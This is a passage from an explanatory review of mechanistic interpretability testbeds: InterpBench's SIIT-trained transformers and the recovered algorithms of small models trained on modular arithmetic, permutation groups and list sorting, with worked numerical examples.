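The last model does indirect object identification, as in the earlier sentence about Mary and John. It has six layers of four heads and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and follows a simplified, three-step version of the circuit that researchers found by hand in GPT-2 small:

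1. A duplicate-token step finds a name that occurs twice, here "John", and outputs the position where it first occurred.
2. An inhibition step copies the name at that position and passes it on.
3. A name-mover step raises the logits of all names except the inhibited one, which leaves "Mary".

Each step corresponds to a whole layer of the transformer. Whether GPT-2 small really works this way doesn't matter here, because training imposed the circuit on the new model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes its own model of the same size, trained in the same way, to measure how many of a circuit's connections a method finds. Training that model took 70 hours on an H100, a much faster card.

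SIIT also lets researchers vary the program and the network separately. Sun and Toneva learned several programs for one task, then trained several transformers to follow each program. This gives pairs of models that produce the same outputs using either the same algorithm or different ones.

### Whether the models follow their circuits

To check the 16 main models and the name model, Gupta and colleagues swapped one component at a time and counted how often the output changed. For components outside the circuit, the median rate was zero in every model, and the highest rate was 9%, in the `frac_prevs` model. In models trained with IIT alone, components outside the circuit often had large effects. Most circuit components had large effects, as they should. The exception was the model that returns its input unchanged, where at least one component in the official circuit had no effect, so a method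 that correctly left it out would be marked wrong.

Mean ablation of single components agreed with swapping, but under zero ablation, components outside the circuit had effects in 8 of the 16 models. The worst case was a model that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones, where zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. In the spam model, zeroing the circuit's components changed no outputs, while zeroing one component outside it changed 10% of them.

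Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. SIIT allows a component outside the circuit to write the same value on every input, like the 2 in the example above, and only zero ablation removes such constants. They probably explain much of the effect of zero-ablating outside components. Consistent with this, most of the outside components with large effects had small outputs that varied little. Gupta and colleagues could not explain what the few exceptions do.

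The result of removing everything outside the circuit at once is harder to dismiss. With mean ablation, the 14 classification models kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. The `frac_prevs` model fell to 0% when answers had to be within 0.05 of the original output to count as right. It scored 84.1% at a tolerance of 0.25, but that margin is generous because the correct answers all lie between 0 and 1.

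One possible reason is that replacing so many components pushes the model into states it never normally enters. Another is that components outside the circuit compensate for one another. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, describe how two unaligned heads could both duplicate the work of the circuit's head, and a later MLP layer could compare all three and ignore whichever one differs. The original SIIT swapped only one unaligned component at a time, so it would never detect this. Their version swaps each unaligned component with a probability of 50%, so several often change together. Gupta and colleagues adopted it for the 69 later models but report the ablation tests only for the original 16, so it is unclear how much it helped.

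An InterpBench circuit is therefore a good guide to how the output depends on the input, as long as researchers test it with swaps, but it doesn't list every component the model needs. The training also constrains only whole heads, so the circuit doesn't specify how much of a head's function comes from where it attends and how much from what it copies.

### Whether the models are realistic

Gupta and colleagues compared their models with natural ones trained on the same tasks. For `frac_prevs`, they measured the KL divergence between the weight distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence from the natural model was 6.87 for the compiled model and only 0.16 for the semi-synthetic one. But KL divergence ignores how the weights are arranged, so shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would leave it unchanged while ruining the model. The low value therefore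 shows little more than that the semi-synthetic model's weights are no longer mostly zero.

The second comparison was of the models' behavior. ACDC automatically searches for a circuit by removing connections whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Gupta and colleagues ran it at many thresholds, mean-ablated the components it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the results for semi-synthetic models had an average correlation of 0.80 with those for natural models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. ACDC also tended to find the circuits in compiled models more easily.

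Models trained with IIT alone came slightly closer to natural ones on both measures, at 0.12 and 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the correlation is higher because IIT leaves many components unrestricted. If so, making the circuit more reliable also makes the model somewhat less realistic.

The semi-synthetic models are still unusual in other ways. Their gradients are very small, which could disadvantage gradient-based methods. The gradients may be small because training continued until both accuracies reached 100%. Tan and colleagues note that models derived from Tracr also lack layer normalization, because Tracr does not use it. The natural models in these comparisons are tiny transformers trained on toy tasks, so the similarity provides little evidence about large language models.

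### How many different circuits there are

The collection is less varied than its 86 models suggest. Tan and colleagues found that 48 of the models have the same circuits as 8 others, once the parts of each head are merged for scoring, and that one released model is defective. The duplication isn't surprising, because tasks such as squaring, cubing or taking the sine of each number need only a lookup table in an MLP layer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels the roles of all 163 components in 84 of the circuits, about two per circuit. Some circuits are larger. In the 16 cases that Tan and colleagues set aside for testing, 15 of them from InterpBench, the circuits have between 2 and 66 connections, out of 110 to 1,520 possible ones.

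Anders and Garriga-Alonso had already reviewed the 16 main tasks and concluded that some don't work as intended and others are pure memorization. They considered five tasks the most robust. The models for two of these five, `frac_prevs` and the bracket-fraction task, did worst under zero ablation.

Adding new models is possible but unreliable. Of the 30 candidates that Tan and colleagues trained, 21 failed to reproduce their program's outputs on new inputs. Gupta and colleagues had found that results depend on the random starting point and on the weight given to the strictness loss, and that some tasks are much more sensitive than others.

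### Several circuits in one model

Each InterpBench model does a single task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders for this reason. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to address this by training several known circuits into one transformer and making them share MLP layers. They hoped the shared layers would develop polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, as many neurons in language models do.

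They designed four tasks by hand: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and keeping only the first occurrence of each token. They first trained each circuit alone, to confirm that a transformer could learn it, and then trained combinations. Every input begins with a token that identifies the task, and one attention head is meant to read it. The circuits share MLP layers but not heads.

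Interchange interventions are awkward in such a model because swapping the task token can pair the bracket task with a sequence of letters, for which the program defines no output. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced each token that didn't belong to the new task with a random one that did. Almost all random bracket strings are unbalanced, so a model can score about 99% on them by always answering "unbalanced". They therefore included many balanced strings in the training set, along with strings that fail in only one of the two possible ways, either by closing a bracket that was never opened or by leaving one open at the end.

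They released the trained models but ran out of time to check whether the neurons were polysemantic, or to train sparse autoencoders on them. They also pointed out that if an autoencoder didn't find the expected features in any such test, either the autoencoder had failed or SIIT hadn't produced those features. The known circuit can't show which explanation is right, because it identifies the MLP layer that does a step but not the directions in activation space that represent it. Gupta and colleagues suggest applying SIIT to subspaces instead of whole heads, which would constrain the features themselves.

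More recent work has studied overlapping circuits and features without SIIT. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) trains a small network, which isn't a transformer, to multiply its input by a fixed random matrix. The input features have overlapping representations, and each affects every output. If only a few features are active at a time, the network divides most naturally into one subnetwork per input feature, with parameters shared between subnetworks. The ground truth is what the researchers expect the network to learn, because the training doesn't enforce it.

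*Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces language models that are sparse by design, so that individual neurons are interpretable and can serve as the reference for testing sparse autoencoders and transcoders. The release covers 35 models of different widths and degrees of sparsity, with checkpoints from throughout training. These models process natural language, which no InterpBench model does. But they aren't trained to follow a chosen program, and nobody decided in advance what their neurons should represent, so the accuracy of the reference depends on how well the researchers interpret those neurons.

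## Recovering the algorithm of a model trained on modular arithmetic

A natural model isn't built from a known program, so researchers have to work out its algorithm from the trained weights. The best-known example is a model that adds modulo 113. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered this model's algorithm and tested their account of it in several ways. Other researchers then found models that add differently, and two groups reached conflicting conclusions about networks trained on a related task.

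### The recipe, and grokking

The model is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, a 128-dimensional residual stream, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalization. Its input is the three tokens `a b =`, and it gives its answer at the "=" position. Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of `a` and `b` and tested it on the rest.

Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single weight update computed on the whole training set. Weight decay, set to a high value of 1, shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

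The model soon gets every training pair right but does badly on the other pairs. Its test accuracy rises to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this long delay between memorizing and generalizing "grokking". Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. Memorized answers don't help with the test pairs, so a model that gets them all right must have learned some general procedure.

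The delay in generalizing depends on the training setup. When trained on at least 60% of the pairs, the model generalized right away, and with 20% or less it had not generalized by the end of training. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, it never generalized. The outcome also depended on the modulus. The model needed a weight decay of 5 for modulus 53 and generalized immediately for modulus 401. A testbed needs a model that generalizes, whether or not there is a delay.

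### The Fourier algorithm

Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the angles of the hour hand add and a full turn returns the hand to the same position. The model adds in the same way, on several clock faces at once. Each face has a whole-number frequency $k$ and places the number $a$ at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The algorithm has four steps.

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$.
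2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. With $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$ for the two angles, the identities are:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights turn the angle back by $C = w_k c$:

$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

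4. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies.

The third step needs no further nonlinearity, because $\cos C$ and $\sin C$ are constants for each $c$ and the weights can store them. The second step is harder, because it multiplies a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. Attention can do this, since a head multiplies what it copies from a token by the weight it gives that token. In this model, each head's weight on $a$ is close to one half plus a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$. Two heads use this weighting to form products, while the other two mostly make the embeddings larger.

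As an example, we can compute 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. With $k=1$, $w$ is $2\pi/7$, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes the cosine −0.223 and the sine −0.975, and the number 4 becomes −0.901 and −0.434. The second step gives

$$\cos(9w) = 0.200 - 0.423 = -0.223, \qquad \sin(9w) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975$$

These are also the cosine and sine of $2w$, so 9 and 2 are the same point on the circle and the model doesn't need a separate step to subtract 7. The last two steps score the candidates.

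| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but only by 0.38. Adding the second increases the margin to 1.60, because the cosines all equal 1 at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. A second frequency matters much more modulo 113. With frequency 14 alone, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990.

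### The evidence that the model uses it

A Fourier transform rewrites a function of the numbers 0 to 112 as a sum of waves, with 56 possible frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding matrix, they found only six frequencies with noticeable amplitudes, and later parts of the model used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Attention weights, neuron activations and logits were periodic too.

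The second line of evidence comes from the matrix of weights between the MLP neurons and the logits. Its rank could be as high as 113, but it is almost exactly 10, with one cosine and one sine direction for each of the five frequencies. The norm of the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. If we project the neurons' activations onto the ten directions, the results are approximately $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, as the second step requires. These functions explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the projections.

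Most individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explain more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

All of this is consistent with the algorithm but doesn't show that the model depends on it. To test this, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation or replaced them with the formula, then measured the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 4.7.

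| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with the fitted products | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and logits | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Remove all other frequencies from the logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |

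Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss considerably. The formula is therefore enough to produce the answers, and the model fails without the parts that the formula describes. Several replacements improved the model, which suggests that they removed mostly noise.

Four more models trained with other random seeds used the same algorithm, each with three or four frequencies, which differed between models. The fitted products approximate the neurons' outputs but don't explain how ReLU produces something close to a product. Yip and colleagues later interpreted the ReLU step as a form of numerical integration.

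### How the algorithm forms during training

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to track the algorithm's development during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies from the logits, so it stays low as long as the model relies on memorized answers.

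| Epochs | Phase | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorization | Training loss and excluded loss fall together |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, while test loss stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Test loss drops suddenly, and the weights shrink sharply |

The model learns the general algorithm well before its test accuracy jumps. The jump comes when weight decay removes the memorized answers, which had been interfering. A model saved at epoch 8,000 would therefore contain both the memorized answers and the Fourier algorithm, so the algorithm alone would be the wrong ground truth for it. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the last layer's weights also usually become visibly organized before the embeddings stabilize.

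Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, measured which components change when a model generalizes. Yang trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 47 and compared each component's Shapley value just before and just after generalization. The Shapley value is a component's average effect over every combination of the other components being intact or ablated. To remove changes that would have happened anyway, Yang subtracted the change over the same period in a control model trained on too little data to generalize.

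Every type of component contributed more after generalization. The embeddings gained 0.99 bits per test example, attention gained 1.01 and the MLP layers gained 0.85. Hidajat and colleagues had predicted that the MLP layers would memorize first and that attention would then take over to generalize. Yang's results contradicted the first part of this prediction. When the models had only memorized, attention already contributed 0.33 bits per training example more than the MLP layers, and it contributed more in all 12 runs.

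The first layer's attention gained more than its MLP, and this held in most of a new set of runs. Fourier components accounted for 67% to 92% of the attention's gain, depending on what value replaced the ablated activations. Yang concludes that training recodes a circuit already spread across the model. For arithmetic modulo 43 but not modulo 53, the effect was also linked to the model's width and number of heads, so such findings may not transfer even between versions of the same task.

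### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar models modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They call the Fourier algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both place the numbers on circles. The Clock adds the two angles, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

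Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the model only needs to find out which line it is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Averaging is linear in the embeddings, so the Pizza doesn't need attention to multiply anything, as *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also points out. The logit for each frequency is

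$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the Clock's logit times a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. Three sums that equal 2 modulo 7 show the difference.

| Sum | $a-b$ | Clock: logit of the right answer | Pizza: logit of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 6 + 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

If the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the center, where all the lines meet and the Pizza algorithm gives every answer nearly the same score. Using several circles fixes this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. In one Pizza model, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

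Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights they fixed to be uniform. The logit of the right answer depended strongly on $a-b$ in the uniform model, as expected from the Pizza algorithm, but not in the standard model. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing $a$'s embedding depends on $b$ and vice versa, so the gradients of a logit with respect to the two embeddings usually differ. The average similarity between these gradients was 33% in the standard model and 99% in the uniform one.

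They also fitted both formulas to the uniform model's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, but the Clock formula, which is wrong for this model, still explained 75%. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit with some noise.

Which algorithm the model learns depends on details that seem minor. Zhong and colleagues blended uniform and learned attention in different proportions. More learned attention led to the Clock and less led to the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary moved as the models became wider, and some models may combine the two algorithms. Many models learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more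 complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those models' algorithms for future work.

### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Two research teams trained networks to predict the combination and disagreed about which algorithm the networks had learned. Most of these networks were simpler than transformers, with an embedding for each input and a single hidden layer. The task was still in use in 2026, when *Grokking as a Subspace Search* trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of rearrangements.

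Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$, so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)$ is the matrix of the combined element $ab$. In their account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is highest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

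Their evidence was similar to the evidence for modular addition. In their main $S_5$ network, the traces for two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the product of the larger representation's matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55. Replacing neurons with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%. Networks trained with different seeds used different representations.

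Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for a one-dimensional representation where it amounts to multiplying two signs. They concluded that the neurons test simple facts about where objects end up. One such neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in position 5 to position 1. Suppose the first rearrangement moves that object to position $r$, and the second moves whatever is in position $l$ to position 1. The neuron adds one number for each:

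| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution if $r$ is this position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution if $l$ is this position | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when $r = l$, which is when the object ends up in position 1. Any positive sum rules this out. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs other neurons with different values to cover those cases. There are 25 facts of this kind, and together they determine the answer. The set of rearrangements that share such a fact is called a coset, and the networks also used other kinds of cosets.

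Stander and colleagues found this pattern in over 99% of the neurons across 228 networks. On their account, only the difference between zero and nonzero should matter, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, a prediction that doesn't follow from the matrix account. The replacement lowered the average loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. They argue that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts, because the number of cosets two elements share is correlated with the trace.

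Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices of a representation permute a small set of vectors, and the network has neurons for every pair of vectors in the set. This structure produces both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. It also explains why networks tend to learn one of two representations of equal dimension rather than the other, since a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

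They tested the explanations by turning each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network in less time than running it on every input. The program builds an idealized network from the explanation and calculates how far the real one can deviate from it. If the explanation leaves out too much, the guarantee drops to zero. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of zero for all 100 networks. Their own explanation gave at least 95% for 45 networks and zero for about half. They inspected the failures and found that many didn't fit their explanation either, even though every network showed both of the earlier patterns.

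A guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, since the program's bound may be too loose. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be true, and got results in the same direction as before. Passing these interventions therefore did little to confirm the explanation, although failing them could have refuted it.

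*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of cosets to modular addition and uses it to reconcile the Clock and the Pizza. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that remainders for smaller divisors can determine a number. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. A prime such as 113 has no such smaller divisors, but a neuron that follows a wave is active only for answers in a certain range of that wave. This narrows down the answer similarly, but less precisely, and several frequencies together identify it.

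McCracken and colleagues prove that, if the frequencies are random, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the rest. The number of frequencies in trained Clock, Pizza and MLP models followed this pattern closely. In this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. They are still different computations, so finding only the shared algorithm doesn't show that a method can tell them apart. McCracken and colleagues leave open whether the same account covers all groups.

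### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

Researchers can also miss a correct algorithm by analyzing the model in the wrong coordinates. Small transformers learn to multiply modulo a prime as well as they learn to add, but in separate 2024 studies, Doshi and colleagues and Furuta and colleagues found that solutions for multiplication used all frequencies, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm.

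Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that the numbers were in the wrong order for the Fourier transform. Modulo a prime, the powers of a suitable number $g$ run through every number except zero. The discrete logarithm of $a$ is the exponent that produces $a$. Modulo 7 we can use $g = 3$:

| Exponent $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3^n$ modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
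| $\cos(2\pi n/6)$ | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

To multiply 3 by 5 modulo 7, we add their exponents, 1 and 5. The powers of 3 repeat every 6 exponents, so the sum of 6 is equivalent to 0, and the answer is $3^0 = 1$. This is correct, since 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Adding exponents turns multiplication modulo 7 into addition modulo 6, which the Fourier algorithm can do.

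The last row shows why earlier researchers missed this. The values form a smooth wave when the numbers are ordered by exponent, but in the usual order, from 1 to 6, they are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1. The model can use the exponent order without calculating any logarithms, because its embedding stores a separate vector for each number and training can place the numbers around the circle in any order.

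Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 with the recipe of Nanda and colleagues and analyzed it both ways.

| Measurement | Usual order | Order of the discrete logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that stand out in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Gini coefficient (0 if all frequencies are equally strong, near 1 if a few dominate) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

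Both columns describe the same weights, so a method that looks for sparse structure in the usual order would fail on this model even if it worked well on addition. Yang also needed exponents to find the Fourier components in models that divide modulo 47.

There is less evidence for multiplication than for addition. Nguyen reports the patterns in the weights and activations but no ablations, and doesn't test whether the model combines the angles as in the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. The patterns appeared for ten primes, but only in about 80% of the random seeds tried modulo 113.

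### What to verify before using such a model as ground truth

Researchers might want to test a method on one of these models because Fourier features also occur in large language models. They should check several things first.

1. Analyze the saved model that the method will run on. A new seed changes the frequencies, and a different width or type of attention can change the algorithm.
2. Fit at least one rival explanation, and look for a measurement on which the two disagree. For the Clock and the Pizza, this is whether the right answer's logit depends on $a-b$.
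3. Keep only the parts that the explanation names, then remove only those parts. Run the same interventions on a model for which the explanation is known to be false, to see whether they can detect the error.
4. Test every input, which takes little time with 12,769 pairs, and look at the results for each value of $a-b$ as well as the average.
5. Decide which output measure counts. In Nanda and colleagues' model, zeroing the route by which the residual stream bypasses the MLP layer left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $9.1 \times 10^{-7}$. A method that includes this route in the circuit would be wrong by the first measure and arguably right by the second.
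6. Record how detailed the known answer is. For the same model, researchers can grade a method on the five frequencies and the ten output directions. They have less to grade it on neuron by neuron, because 79 of the 512 neurons don't fit the single-frequency description well.

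## Recovering how small models sort and count

Small transformers can learn to sort a list, find its largest number or count its letters almost perfectly. But two models with the same perfect accuracy may use different algorithms, as with the Clock and the Pizza. Which algorithm a model learns depends on the random seed, the size of the model and how close together the numbers in the training lists are.

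### Sorting in one attention layer

McDougall (2023) explained in *Mech Interp Challenge* how a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP sorts a list. The input is the unsorted list, then a separator token (SEP), then the sorted list. At each position from SEP onward, the model has to predict the next number in the sorted list. It attends to the smallest number that is larger than the current one and copies it. The compiled `sort_unique` model instead calculates the final place of every number at once.

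Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a two-head model of this kind on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. Both parts of the algorithm are visible in the weights. The matrix $W_E W_{QK} W_E^\top$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, has a row for each current token and a column for each token it could attend to. In a typical row, the diagonal entry is low, the entry just to its right is the highest, and the entries after that decrease. The pattern sometimes breaks down far from the diagonal, probably because the training lists rarely contain such large gaps. The corresponding matrix for $W_{OV}$ has positive entries on its diagonal, so attending to 12 raises the logit of 12.

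McDougall's example is the list 7, 5, 12, 3. To see the algorithm in numbers, suppose that a larger number scores 10 minus its distance from the current one, that SEP counts as 0 when it is the current token, and that everything else scores 0. (These scores are invented, but they have the right shape.)

| Current token | Score of 3 | Score of 5 | Score of 7 | Score of 12 | Output | Attention on that number |
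|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 7 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 87% |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 88% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 99% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 95% |

Close numbers are the hardest to separate. When the current token is 3, the scores of 5 and 7 differ by 2, so 5 gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much attention as 7. If the list contained 6 instead of 7, the ratio would be only 2.7. A steeper slope would help, but the scores can't fall steeply across all 50 numbers in a row without very large weights.

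This may be why the two heads divide the numbers between them. Early in training, both heads copy overlapping ranges. Later, each head copies only certain blocks of neighboring numbers, a division Urdshals and Urdshals call vocabulary-splitting. Scores can fall more steeply within a short block. When Urdshals and Urdshals varied the average gap between neighbors in the sorted training lists, smaller gaps led to shorter blocks and steeper slopes, and the product of slope and average gap stayed roughly constant. They didn't change the slopes directly to see which gaps the model could then handle, so the explanation rests on this correlation.

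Training on lists with an average gap of about 2.2, instead of the usual 4.7, led to a different arrangement. One head copied the whole range of numbers, while the other attended to the same numbers but lowered their logits, because its output matrix had a negative diagonal. This is copy-suppression, which researchers first found in GPT-2. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its mean left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly, so the head apparently makes the model a little more confident in its answers.

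The spread of the gaps matters as well as their average. Among datasets with similar average gaps, those with the least variation produced models in which one head was practically switched off. More variation led to copy-suppression, and still more to vocabulary-splitting. The order of training can matter too. A vocabulary-splitting model changed to copy-suppression when training continued on lists with small gaps, but a copy-suppressing model did not change to vocabulary-splitting when training continued on ordinary lists.

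These differences affect how researchers should score a method that looks for important heads. In a vocabulary-splitting model, each head handles its own numbers, so a correct circuit should include both. In a copy-suppressing model, one head is enough for full accuracy, and the other belongs in the circuit only if the score depends on the loss. Urdshals and Urdshals tried only three seeds of their main model, across which the number of blocks varied by up to one and the other results held.

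### Sorting in two layers

Sorting doesn't require a second attention layer, and models trained from different random seeds differ in whether they use it. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers, with one head and one MLP per layer, to sort lists of 16 different integers. They left out positional encodings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence, because a model that relies on absolute positions can't handle lists longer than those it was trained on. Each training step used new random lists, so the models could not succeed by memorizing them.

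The trained models sorted 16 numbers perfectly. When the second attention layer was removed, models trained from some seeds still sorted every list, others sorted almost none, and hardly any fell in between. Gatmiry and colleagues call a model single-stage if it works without that layer and two-stage if it doesn't. Removing the first attention layer made every model fail.

Two-stage models also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while single-stage models failed on them. The likely reason is that numbers in longer lists are closer together. If the integers run from 1 to 256, the average gap between sorted neighbors is about 15 in a list of 16 numbers, 2 in a list of 128, and exactly 1 in a list of all 256. Single-stage models can't reliably sort consecutive integers even at the training length, but random lists of 16 almost never consist of consecutive integers, so the models' measured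 accuracy at that length is still 100%.

Training on longer lists reduces this weakness. Single-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers correctly predicted 89% of the steps in a fully consecutive list, compared with 100% for two-stage models. When trained on lists of 64 numbers, single-stage models also reached 100%.

In a single-stage model, attention goes mostly to the correct next number but partly to several larger ones, and the MLPs apparently select the right one. In a two-stage model, the first attention layer attends to the correct number about 86% of the time at average gaps, and the second about 99.5% of the time. Gatmiry and colleagues think the first layer supplies a rough upper limit for the next number, which leaves the second layer a smaller range to search.

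They tested this by forcing the first layer to attend to a number they chose. When the current number was 250, the second layer usually attended to a number between 250 and the chosen one, but it stopped following the chosen number once that exceeded about 300. They also redirected each layer's attention to a wrong number to see whether the prediction followed. The prediction nearly always followed the second layer's attention, except at the smallest gaps. The first layer's direct contribution to the output mattered only for small gaps and had almost no effect at a gap of 20.

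The removal test gives reliable ground truth about whether a model needs its second attention layer. How the layers work together is less certain, because two-stage models differ. When the next number is only 1 larger, most can predict it without the second layer, but a minority can't. A researcher could therefore grade a method on whether it identifies the layers a model needs, but would need further experiments on the particular seed to grade a more detailed explanation.

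Small changes to the initial weights can decide which solution the model learns. With an initial scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 seeds produced two-stage solutions. Raising only the second layer's scale to 0.013 produced them in all cases, and raising only the first layer's to 0.012 produced none. Larger vocabularies also favored two-stage solutions, while wider embeddings favored single-stage ones.

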